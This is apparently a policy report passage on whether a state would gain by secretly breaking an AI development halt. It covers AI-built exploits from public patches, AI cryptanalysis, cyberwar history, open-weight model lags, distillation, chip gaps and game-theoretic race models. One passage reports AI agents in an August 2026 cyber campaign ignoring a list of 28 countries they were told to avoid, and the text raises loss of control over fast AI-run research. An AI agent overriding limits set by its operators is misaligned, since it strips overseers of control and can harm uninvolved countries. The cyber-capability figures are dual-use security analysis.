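Formal verification offers a more durable defence than finding bugs one at a time. An engineer writes down exactly what a program must never do, then constructs a mathematical proof that the program cannot do it, and a computer checks every step. The proof covers every input within its stated assumptions, including inputs that nobody has tested.

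Formal verification has long taken too much work for ordinary software. Engineers needed about 20 person-years to verify seL4, the small core of an operating system. AI that writes proofs could greatly reduce this work, and nobody would have to trust the AI's reasoning, because proof-checking software would reject any faulty step.

A more capable model usually finds flaws that a weaker one missed, but no model can find a flaw that a correct proof has ruled out. A state that stopped at the threshold could use the models it already had to prove its most important software safe during the halt. A defector's gain, M(c) − M(t), would then shrink in the areas that the proofs covered.

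A proof covers only part of what can go wrong. The seL4 proof assumes that the hardware works as designed, and no proof about a program stops somebody from using a stolen password. seL4 has only about 10,000 lines of code, while a browser has millions. Extending the method to old systems would be especially hard, because somebody would first have to work out what the software is supposed to do.

### The gap between a fix and its users

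When developers publish a fix, they also reveal where the flaw was. Until users install the update, an attacker who studies the fix can use the flaw against them. Security engineers call this interval the patch gap. Users once had some protection during the gap, because turning a fix into an attack took a skilled person days or weeks.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that tested how much of that protection remains. The team gave GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), only the information that was public when each version of Firefox came out. The model built working attacks on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The team allowed up to 48 hours per attack, and the fastest took 12.

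Firefox ships a new version every week. If attackers need 12 to 48 hours and the repaired version arrives after seven days, they have five to six and a half days to attack, plus however long each user takes to update. However, the team spent more than $100,000 on Firefox before the attacks became this cheap, and it failed against Google Chrome after spending about as much. Still, the attacks on the newest versions also relied on an unpublished flaw, so Mozilla's big clean-up in April had not left Firefox free of serious flaws.

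There are similar reports from outside experiments. In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Madhavapeddy (2026) describes publicly proposing a fix for a web library and finding, within minutes, that somebody was probing his server for the flaw. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reports that Google discovered an AI tool built to turn fixes into attacks.

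*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, cites data in which the average time between a flaw's disclosure and its confirmed use in an attack fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 20 hours in April 2026. The fall is probably real but smaller than it looks, because the averages for older years include flaws exploited years after disclosure, and recently disclosed flaws have not yet had time to be exploited that late.

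A browser can update itself overnight, but a power station may have to shut down to install a fix. IAPS cites a 2024 survey of 150 organisations in which only 15% updated their industrial control systems at least monthly. Some of these systems will never get a fix because their makers no longer support them. CyberScoop's *Here's how cyber heavyweights in the US and UK are dealing with Mythos* describes a report by security specialists, including several former senior American officials, who expect attackers to benefit first. A criminal or an intelligence service can adopt a new tool without the testing and approvals that a large organisation needs.

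Installing updates quickly also carries risks. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some hospitals postponed operations. Armed forces that rush out fixes run a similar risk, so in a war they might reasonably delay some fixes to keep their systems running.

### What a secret lead in codebreaking would be worth

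A state that could read its enemies' messages might hold an advantage without anyone else noticing. AI has recently made this a practical concern. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks that its researchers found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital messages that was designed to withstand future quantum computers. The other works against a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Anthropic considers both substantial research advances, but neither affects any system in use.

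On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about a more serious discovery. It said that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government and are withholding their methods. They do not regard the weaknesses as an immediate threat to the public. The newer American post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers, do not have these weaknesses.

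Outsiders cannot yet judge how serious the weaknesses are. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government has named the algorithms or explained whether the findings break them or only weaken the mathematical assumptions behind them. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and relevant to algorithms in use. He did not think criminals could exploit it, so he expected it to remain a matter for national security agencies.

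If a government had made this discovery, kept it secret and been able to use it to read some messages, its monopoly might not have lasted long, because two companies found such weaknesses independently within a few months. The exact dates are secret, and both companies are American, so their experience doesn't show how soon a Chinese laboratory would have done the same. The gap could be larger in a halt, because a defector's newer model might find weaknesses that no threshold-level model could, and the other states would not learn of the danger by finding those weaknesses themselves.

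The other limit is how soon the victims change their encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing the vulnerable methods within seven months, in the first half of 2027. British guidance gives organisations until the end of 2030 to move even their highest-priority systems, which would leave a codebreaker about four years. About 70% of British internet traffic already uses post-quantum encryption, but the most valuable secrets may be in the other 30%. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green as saying that there "could not be a better time" for AI to become good at codebreaking, because the world is already replacing its encryption algorithms.

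The victims would change faster if they knew about the weakness, so a codebreaker would try hard to keep them from finding out. Britain kept its reading of Germany's Enigma messages secret throughout the Second World War. Even so, Germany added a fourth rotor to the machines on its Atlantic submarines in February 1942, and the British could not read those submarines' messages for about ten months. Routine changes can end a secret advantage even when the victim suspects nothing.

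Later defences cannot protect messages that somebody has already recorded. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Urges Immediate Move to Post-Quantum Encryption After AI Cryptography Warnings*, reports a US National Security Agency warning that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later. A recorded order to move a battalion is worthless within days, while the design of a submarine or the name of a spy can matter for decades. The advantage from reading such secrets lasts as long as the information stays useful.

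Harry Hinsley, the official historian of British intelligence in the Second World War, thought that breaking Enigma and other German ciphers shortened the war by at least two years. But the Allies still needed armies and ships to act on what they read. A codebreaking lead on this scale would count as an operational advantage, but not a decisive one against a nuclear-armed rival.

### What cyberattacks have achieved in wars

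The tests measure whether a model can take over a network, but a government at war would also want to know what effect that would have. Most of the evidence on this comes from Russia's war against Ukraine. About an hour before Russian troops invaded on 24 February 2022, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network run by the American company Viasat. Thousands of German wind turbines lost their remote connection, and Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems. The Ukrainian official Victor Zhora first said the attack had caused a huge loss of communications, but later said that the army had mainly used landlines, with satellite links as a backup.

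*Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine* (2022), Jon Bateman's review of the war's first months for the Carnegie Endowment, concluded that destructive cyberattacks may have modestly helped the initial invasion but did negligible damage afterwards. Russia's hackers could not keep up the intense pace of the first few weeks. Ukraine was also well prepared, with years of practice against Russian hackers and a lot of help from Western companies.

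Cyber attacks on power grids have been impressive, but the outages have been short. In December 2015, Russian hackers cut off about 225,000 Ukrainian customers for up to six hours, after at least six months of preparation. Engineers restored the power by driving to the substations and operating the switches by hand. To keep the power off, the hackers would have needed to succeed four times a day against engineers who had been warned. In April 2022, Ukrainian defenders found and removed a similar attack before it could cut the power. Another attack worked that October, but Russian missiles were hitting the grid at the same time and did far more damage.

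The largest cyber disruption of the war came in December 2023, when hackers wiped thousands of computers at Kyivstar, Ukraine's biggest mobile operator. About 24 million customers lost service, many for days. Illia Vitiuk, then the head of cybersecurity at Ukraine's security service, said that the hackers had been inside the company's network since at least May, and that the attack had little effect on the army because it did not depend on ordinary mobile phones.

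In *Invisible Digital Front* (2019), Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov compared the timing of more than 1,800 cyberattacks with that of more than 26,000 military actions in eastern Ukraine between 2014 and 2016. They found that the cyberattacks had no measurable effect on the fighting. But most of the cyberattacks were fairly crude, and the method could not detect espionage that helped a commander months later.

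The best recent case for cyberattack as a military tool is the American raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. President Trump said afterwards that American expertise had turned off most of the lights in Caracas, and General Caine credited Cyber Command with helping to clear a path for the aircraft. Explosions also damaged parts of the grid that night, so it is unclear how much of the blackout the hackers caused. The raid lasted only a few hours, so a blackout of that length was enough.

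### How much of that record AI could change

Lennart Maschmeyer explains the disappointing record in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021). Hackers want speed, a large effect and control over the result, but improving any of these usually makes the others worse. A fast attack leaves less time to study the target, so it tends to do less damage or spread beyond where it was intended. NotPetya, which Russian hackers released in Ukraine in 2017, did about $10 billion of damage around the world, including to Russian companies.

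AI should ease part of this problem. Studying a network and building tools for it takes skilled people months, and AISI's ranges test much of the same work. The security company Mandiant estimated that Russia's hackers may have developed the industrial part of their October 2022 attack in as little as two months. An AI that did such work in days could prepare many attacks at once and replace each one that defenders stopped. Bateman's finding that Russia could not sustain its pace of attacks would then be a poor guide to the next war, because the slowdown was partly due to a shortage of people.

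AI agents may make cyber attacks harder to control. The agents in the August 2026 campaign had a list of 28 countries to avoid but did not follow it. A government that wants to disable a rival's radar without affecting the networks used for nuclear orders would have good reason to hesitate before using such agents.

AI also does little to remove the reasons successful attacks have had limited effects. Engineers can still operate switches by hand, and armies can keep landlines and couriers. Once a war has started, a missile often destroys a substation more reliably than malware does, and replacing a burnt transformer takes much longer than restarting a computer. The wartime record is therefore good evidence of how much one attack achieves but weak evidence of what thousands of simultaneous attacks would do, since nobody has tried that against a country whose hospitals, water and payments all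 depend on computers. NCSC's *Cyber chief* predicts AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years.

### Brief and lasting cyber advantages

An attack that the victim notices usually gives only a brief advantage. The victim restores its systems within hours or days and then repairs the flaw, often for everyone who uses the same software. The rival's time to react after first use (r in the formula for the usable window) is about a week for a well-run browser and perhaps a few days for a power grid with experienced engineers. A state could still plan around such a short window, as the United States seems to have done in Caracas, but it would have to achieve its aims before power was restored.

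An attacker can maintain a stock of unused flaws by finding new ones as old ones are repaired. If a state finds 20 usable flaws a month and each lasts three months before somebody repairs it, the state will have about 60 (20 × 3) at any time. If defenders cut the survival time to one month, the stock falls to 20, and the attacker must triple its rate of discovery to get back to 60. IAPS expects states with a lot of computing power to search for flaws on demand in whatever software a target uses. This advantage lasts only as long as the attacker has more chips or a better model than the defender. In AISI's tests, open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking.

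Hidden access to a network can last for years. In February 2024, American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had kept access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years. Such access takes little effort to maintain, and an attacker can save it for the first day of a war. A state could use a few months of superior AI to gain hidden access to many networks, and still have some of it long after its rivals had caught up. Attackers can also exploit old industrial equipment that nobody updates, and recorded messages whose contents stay valuable, over similarly long periods.

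Quiet intrusions of this kind therefore give a state its best cyber reason to defect from a halt. They suit a small secret team, and they can outlast the lead in AI that made them possible. But a state does not have to train past the threshold to attempt them, because threshold-level models can already find many flaws in neglected systems. The extra gain from defecting would come mainly from well-defended networks that threshold-level attackers fail to breach but a better model might. The owners of those networks are also best able to use the halt to search for intruders, replace old equipment and prove their most important software correct.

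## Measurements of how quickly rivals catch up

A state that gains a military advantage by breaking a halt keeps it only until its rivals have a comparable model and can use it. Researchers have fairly often measured the lead L, which is the time rivals take to get a comparable model. They usually compare the best open-weight model with the best closed models, whose parameters the developers keep private. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese and most of the leading closed ones are American, so the comparison also shows roughly how far China trails the United States.

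### How to measure a lag

To measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, researchers give many models the same tests and combine the results into one score. They take the best open-weight model's score, find when a closed model first reached it, and count the days in between. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses this method with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier.

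The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November. It then grew by a day every day because no better open-weight model came out. Measuring on release day therefore shows the lag at its smallest. Release-day lags also vary a lot. In Raschka's data, they were 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo.

The method also measures a past delay, which is how long ago the leaders had the capabilities that the followers have now. A government would want to know how long the followers will take to reach the leaders' current level. The best closed model on 3 December scored 368, and nobody can measure how long an open-weight model will take to match it until one does. The lead L in the formula for the usable window is this future delay. It equals the measured lag if the followers stay the same length of time behind, but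 it is longer if the leaders are pulling away.

### Why the estimates differ

| What the researchers compared | Estimated lag of open-weight models | Date of estimate |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Raschka) | 93 days, or 64 at release | December 2026 |
| General ability (Epoch AI) | 4 months on average | May 2026 |
| Hacking (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 |
| Hacking (AISI) | 4 to 7 months | Mid-2026 |
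| Benchmarks with public questions | 4 to 6 months | 2026 |
| Benchmarks with private questions | 8 to 10 months | 2026 |

The last two rows, one for public questions and one for private, come from a comparison of 17 benchmarks, and the difference between them is probably the most important in the table. Public questions can end up in a model's training data, and developers can tune a model to do well on them. Private questions are harder to prepare for, so a larger lag on them suggests that public scores overstate the ability of open-weight models. The private figure may be somewhat too high. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty set-up there can lower a model's score. Even so, the private figure is probably more relevant to military use, because an army's problems are more like unseen questions than a public test.

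The lag also depends on which ability is tested. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, as well as the six to seven months in hacking. AISI found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, matched the best closed models from four months earlier on short hacking tasks. On AISI's simulated networks, which require a long series of steps, it only got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI has few such networks and treats that result as weaker evidence. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but well below the strongest closed American models.

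Small differences in score can change the measured lag by months. On Epoch AI's index, GLM-5.1 scored 149.9 in April 2026, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5 from eight months earlier. Thirteen days later, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, which put it above GPT-5 and made Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from five months earlier, the natural comparison. A difference of less than two points therefore cut the apparent lag by about three months, while Epoch AI's confidence interval for Kimi K2.6 spans almost eleven points. An average over many models, such as Epoch AI's average of four months, is more reliable than any single comparison.

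It is also unclear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag rose from three months to four, which suggests slight widening. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. But AISI found that the lag in hacking shrank from between six and ten months through most of 2025.

Lags measured in ordinary times may be a poor guide to the lead a state could gain by breaking a halt, because that state would be hoping for an unusually large jump in ability. GLM-5.2 caught up with closed models from before Claude Mythos Preview, which brought one of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has recorded. AISI warns that this result does not predict how soon an open-weight model will repeat such a jump.

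### Models that outsiders cannot test

These measurements use public release dates, but a company has a model for some time before it releases it. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release altogether. The true lead between two developers is

true lead = measured lag + h₁ − h₂,

where h₁ is the time the leader holds its model back and h₂ is the time the follower does. With a measured lag of four months, a leader that waits three months before release and a follower that waits one, the true lead is six months. If the follower is the more secretive of the two, the true lead is shorter than the measured one.

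American companies certainly have unreleased models, and OpenAI has included one in a chart of its progress. Much less is known about unreleased Chinese models. In April 2026 the Chinese company Alibaba released a closed model, Qwen 3.6 Max, on the same day that Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 with open weights. The closed model scored slightly lower in Epoch AI's data, so at that point China's open-weight models were a fair guide to its best public ones. That may change, as Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Alibaba has shown signs of keeping more of its models closed. A company working for the Chinese army might also keep its models secret.

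### How rivals catch up

A company can save a great deal of work through distillation, in which it puts huge numbers of questions to a leading rival's model and trains its own model on the answers. The method works well when the new model is not much smaller than the old one. DeepSeek-R1, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, scores 71.5% on a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. A model with 32 billion parameters distilled from it scores 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scores 33.8%.

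Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens this way, compared with the roughly 4 billion that are enough to distill DeepSeek-R1. It guesses that distillation lets a company reach a given level of broad ability with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. If distillation cut the computing power needed to a quarter, a company with a tenth of its rival's computing power would compete as if it had two-fifths.

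The leaders can partly close this channel by keeping their best models to themselves or selling them only to chosen customers. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that a crackdown on distillation, along with export controls, could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

Ideas also spread without access to a model, because once one laboratory shows that something is possible, others know it is worth trying. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months of its release. Several laboratories built reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, within months of OpenAI's first one. But even a follower that immediately understood a new method would need perhaps three months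 to train a model with it, and the leader would make further progress in the meantime.

The quickest way for a rival to catch up is to steal the file of trained weights, which gives it the same model on the day of the theft. *Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, cites a five-level scale of computer security on which only the top level can stop a determined attack by a well-resourced state. AI companies generally reach level two or three, and nobody expects to reach four or five with a few months of quick fixes. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project judge that if an American company soon built an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers, China could probably steal the method for training it and might be able to steal the weights too.

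Rivals can download open-weight models without having to steal them. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers from several Chinese institutions, including the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama into a tool called ChatBIT. They trained it further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue so that it could help process intelligence and answer questions for commanders. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Meta had no practical way to enforce this once the army had the model. The case shows that Chinese military researchers will use American models, but not that any Chinese unit has fielded one. The researchers also need American models less now, because the best American open-weight model trails the best Chinese one by about three months in Raschka's data.

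Open-weight models can also be cheap to run, which helps a country that is short of chips. AISI calculated that one long run on its simulated company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. However, the DeepSeek model got less far, and a model's price does not necessarily reflect how much computing power it uses.

Most of these channels work because companies compete in public. A state that secretly trained past a halt threshold would not sell access to its model, publish its weights or let its researchers change jobs, so its rivals could not distill the model or learn from its example. They could still steal it, but only after discovering that it existed. Such a state might therefore keep its lead longer than the measured lags. Secrecy would also slow its own progress by depriving it of outside customers and of ideas from other laboratories.

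### China's shortage of chips

China's main weakness is computing power. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on it as two leading Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu, combined. One of China's largest AI data centres is Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (November 2026) uses company statements and satellite images of the site's cooling equipment to estimate that it has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip used as a common unit. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimate that this is roughly 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, which implies that Colossus 2 has the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s. Epoch AI expects Horinger to grow to the equivalent of about 141,000 H100s by early 2028, still far behind Colossus 2.

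China has plenty of electricity but too few AI chips, because American export controls keep out both the best chips and the best equipment for making them. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to an AI chip fast enough to keep it busy. More memory would only partly close the gap, because each Nvidia chip does more with the memory it has. According to Epoch AI, even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory in 2028 as Chinese factories could supply, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

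But comparing two data centres, or two chip companies, exaggerates China's disadvantage, because Chinese companies also rent computers abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), relaying a report in the South China Morning Post, puts this rented capacity at the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about twelve times Horinger's capacity. Rented chips would be much less useful than domestic ones for breaking a halt, since the owner of a foreign data centre can watch for large training runs and cut the customer off. A Chinese government that wanted to train in secret would have to rely mostly on domestic chips.

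Chinese companies have so far stayed within months of the frontier despite the chip shortage. DeepSeek trained R1 with perhaps a tenth of the computing power that OpenAI used for the comparable o1, though the figure for o1 is largely a guess. Matching an existing model takes less computing power than developing it first. The shortage would hurt China more if the side with more chips could speed up its research by running more copies of an AI researcher.

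### Whether the gap or the level matters

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any particular level of AI ability, such as AGI, would give its first owner power over everybody below it, although people who expect AI to bring dominance often imagine such a level. They number successive levels of capability from 1 upwards and ask whether a country at level N could dominate one at level N − 1. If progress is fairly continuous, it probably could not, because one step makes too little difference. It might need to be at level 30 while its rival was at level 15. On this view, dominance depends on the size of the gap, so a country could reach AGI first and still have far too small a lead.

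If a new level arrived every two months, for example, a six-month lead would be a gap of three levels, and a gap of fifteen would require a lead of two and a half years. All the measured lags are far shorter than that. Followers can also distill or steal the leader's models, and a frightened rival might sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres before the gap grew large enough.

The argument is strongest against a claim of complete dominance. A gap of three levels could still matter a lot in a single campaign, especially if one of those steps made a new kind of attack possible. Mythos Preview, for example, was a single model that could do things on a simulated network that no earlier model could. The argument also assumes that the gap cannot grow quickly, which is the assumption that AI-run research is most likely to make false.

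### How AI-run research could widen a lead

If AI does much of the work of improving AI, the country with the best models may also progress fastest. In November 2026 METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI was therefore speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. They all now expect an AI that is better at research than the best humans to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

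Suppose a leader is four months ahead and speeds up to 1.7 times the old pace, while its rival continues at the old pace. After a year, the leader has made 20.4 months' worth of ordinary progress and the rival 12. Including the original four-month lead, the rival would need 12.4 months at its own pace to reach the leader's current ability. But a researcher who looked back for the date when the leader had the rival's current ability would find a lag of only 7.3 months. Looking back therefore understates a lead that is widening because the leader has sped up.

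If a new level takes two months at the old pace and the leader starts three levels ahead, a speed-up of 1.7 would take almost three years to produce the fifteen-level gap that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have in mind. A speed-up of five would take six months. The case for dominance thus depends on AI speeding up research far more than METR thinks it does now. Lifland and colleagues expect this to happen once AI can replace human researchers.

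A rival that speeds up in the same way a few months later falls no further behind in time, so the delay grows only if the leader has something the rival cannot copy. Chips are the obvious candidate. Epoch AI points out that companies with more computing power can run more copies of the best models on their own research, which could widen the gap in ability even if the gap in computing power stayed the same.

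Outsiders disagree about how much of the recent acceleration comes from AI. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, analysed figures OpenAI published on how well its models predict text after the first stage of training. The prediction error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer gw (2026) gives a more ordinary explanation, which is that OpenAI had struggled for two years to make this stage of training larger, and when it succeeded, two years of human research and a stock of unused computing power took effect together. If gw is right, the error will soon stop falling so fast.

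A comment added to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) also questions the figures for Anthropic. It observes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company began training models to reason, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Both companies may have had the same one-off boost at different times. Nobody at the time attributed OpenAI's speed-up to AI agents, which were not yet good enough to have caused it.

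The measures conflict. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that prediction error measured after the first stage of training does not depend on the later stage, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's researchers noted in December that two broader indices of ability do not show the same break in trend. They hypothesized that models may differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

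The lags measured so far don't show American companies widening their lead over rivals. The shortest release-day lag Raschka mentions was the 64 days between Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. These lags are only weak evidence against a widening lead, because the method is slow to detect one and leaves out unreleased models.

A halt would make AI-run research more valuable to a state that secretly broke it, because its rivals would have stopped. If that state worked at 1.7 times the ordinary pace for a year without anyone noticing, it would gain about 20 months' worth of progress, and at five times the pace it would gain five years' worth. A secret programme would probably have fewer chips than an open one, though, and might not reach either pace. Very fast progress also makes it more likely that nobody controls the result, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply to the argument from an intelligence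 explosion. The lead would then be just as long but worth less to the state that had it.

### From a lead to a usable window

The earlier formula, W = min(L + R, D) − F, converts the lead L into a usable window W. F and R are the leader's and the rival's fielding times, and D is the month in which countermeasures start to work. The numbers below, in months, are illustrative, though the fielding times are within the range that armed forces have achieved.

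| Case | L | F | R | D | Usable window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New weapons, both sides equally slow | 6 | 36 | 36 | 40 | 4 months, from month 36 |
| New weapons, rival adopts faster | 6 | 36 | 24 | 40 | None |
| Cyberattack | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 months, from month 1 |
| Both sides equally slow, no countermeasure | 6 | 36 | 36 | Never | 6 months, from month 36 |
| Both sides equally fast, no countermeasure | 6 | 1 | 1 | Never | 6 months, from month 1 |

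If both sides are equally slow to field new weapons, the leader would have them in month 36 and the rival in month 42. The rival's countermeasures would work from month 40, so the leader's advantage would last four months. If the rival needs only 24 months to field the weapons, it would have them in month 30, six months before the leader. The country with the worse AI would then have the advantage until the leader fields its own weapons or finds a countermeasure.

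In the cyber case, the leader is ready after one month. The rival would have its own version after seven months, but its defences improve after four, so the leader's advantage lasts three months. That is slightly less than in the slow case, but it comes almost three years sooner, when the rival has had little time to learn about the capability or prepare for it.

In the last two rows F and R cancel, so the window equals the lead, and slow adoption alone delays an advantage without removing it. The sceptics' argument also requires the rival either to adopt faster than the leader by at least the length of the lead, or to have countermeasures ready before the leader is ready. A long fielding time makes early countermeasures more likely, since it gives the rival years to notice and react.

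In this calculation, the disagreement over lags matters most when the rival has no effective countermeasure. In the cyber case, the window is three months for any lead of three months or more, so it makes no difference whether the true lag is Raschka's 93 days or the ten months suggested by private benchmarks. In the case of equally slow fielding with countermeasures, raising the lead from three months to ten adds only one month to the window. Researchers have several estimates of how long a rival takes to match a model, but none of how long it would take to blunt an attack by AI more capable than any it has seen.

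## Models of whether belief or fact drives defection

A government would have to decide whether to break a halt without knowing how long its usable window would last, or whether it would have one at all. Game theorists model such a choice by giving each outcome a payoff, which is a number for how much the government wants it, and weighting that payoff by how likely the government believes the outcome to be. The decision therefore depends on the government's beliefs, even though the facts later determine what it gets.

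### How doubt about dominance changes the incentive to race

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine two states that each choose whether to race to AGI or hold back. Racing corresponds to defecting from a halt, and holding back to complying with it. The paper starts with the payoffs an advocate of racing would assume, then changes them as its argument proceeds. Each row below gives one state's payoffs, and the other state's are the same.

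| Assumption added | Both halt | Race alone | Halt alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The winner dominates | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| A race brings severe risks | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Dominance is doubtful | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Cooperation brings extra benefits | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

On the advocate's assumptions, racing is the dominant strategy, meaning that it gives a state a higher payoff whatever the other state does. Racing gives 4 instead of 3 if the other state halts, and 2 instead of 0 if the other races. Both states therefore race and get 2, though both would get 3 if they halted, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Adding the risks of a race, such as losing control of the AI, lowers the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, but racing is still each state's best choice because halting while the other races gives 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include these risks only when both states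 race, though a state racing alone could also lose control of its AI.

Doubt about dominance lowers the payoff for racing alone to 3, the same as for a mutual halt. Racing then does no better than halting if the rival halts, but it still does better if the rival races, so a government with even a slight doubt that its rival will halt would still race. Halting becomes the better choice only in the last row, where the two states also gain from working together on safety. That row is an assurance game, in which each state prefers to halt if it expects the other to do so.

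### How much doubt and trust a halt needs

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of their numbers matters, so their tables cannot show how much doubt would be enough. The following extension, which is not theirs, uses illustrative payoffs to work this out. Let p be the probability a government assigns to gaining dominance if it races alone, and q the probability it assigns to the rival halting. The payoff is 3 for a mutual halt, 1 for mutual racing, and 0 for halting alone. The payoff for racing alone is 4 if it brings dominance and 2 if it does not, so its expected payoff is 2 + 2p. The second row of their table corresponds to p = 1 and the third to p = 0.5.

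Halting then has an expected payoff of 3q, and racing has q(2 + 2p) + (1 − q). Halting is better when

q > 1/(2 − 2p).

This version assumes that a state loses just as much by halting alone whether or not AI can bring dominance. If it loses less when dominance is unlikely, halting alone might pay 1 − p instead of 0. The condition then becomes

q > p/(1 − p).

| Believed chance of dominance, p | Trust needed if halting alone pays 0 | Trust needed if halting alone pays 1 − p |
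|---|---|---|
| 0 | Above 0.50 | Above 0 |
| 0.1 | Above 0.56 | Above 0.11 |
| 0.25 | Above 0.67 | Above 0.33 |
| 0.4 | Above 0.83 | Above 0.67 |
| 0.5 or more | Never enough | Never enough |

A government can have two motives for racing here, temptation and fear. Temptation is the extra payoff from racing while the rival halts, which is (2 + 2p) − 3, or 2p − 1. When p is above 0.5, this is positive, and racing is the better choice even if the government fully trusts its rival to halt. When p is below 0.5, a government would prefer a mutual halt and would race only out of fear. Fear is the loss from halting while the rival races, which is 1 in the first version and p in the second.

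Correcting a mistaken belief would do more good in the version where governments fear only dominance. Lowering p from 0.4 to 0.1 then cuts the trust needed from 0.67 to 0.11. If governments also fear smaller losses, such as a rival's operational advantage in a war over Taiwan, the same correction cuts it only from 0.83 to 0.56, and they would still need good evidence that their rival had stopped.

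A state may also rate its own chance of dominating differently from its rival's. If it puts its own chance of dominating by racing alone at a, and its rival's at b, the condition in the second version becomes q > b/(1 − 2a + b). A trailing state might think it could never dominate (a = 0) but that the leader might (b = 0.5). It would then halt if it put the chance of the leader halting above 0.33. If it came to believe that b was only 0.1, that threshold would fall to 0.09. Telling it that it could not win the race would not change its decision, because it already thinks so. For a confident leader, the estimate of its own prospects would matter more.

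### What happens when the belief is wrong

Suppose a government believes that p is 0.6 when the true chance is 0.1, and its rival is sure to halt. Because of this mistaken belief, the government expects a payoff of 3.2 from racing and 3 from halting, so it races. At the true chance, racing gives it an average payoff of only 2.2.

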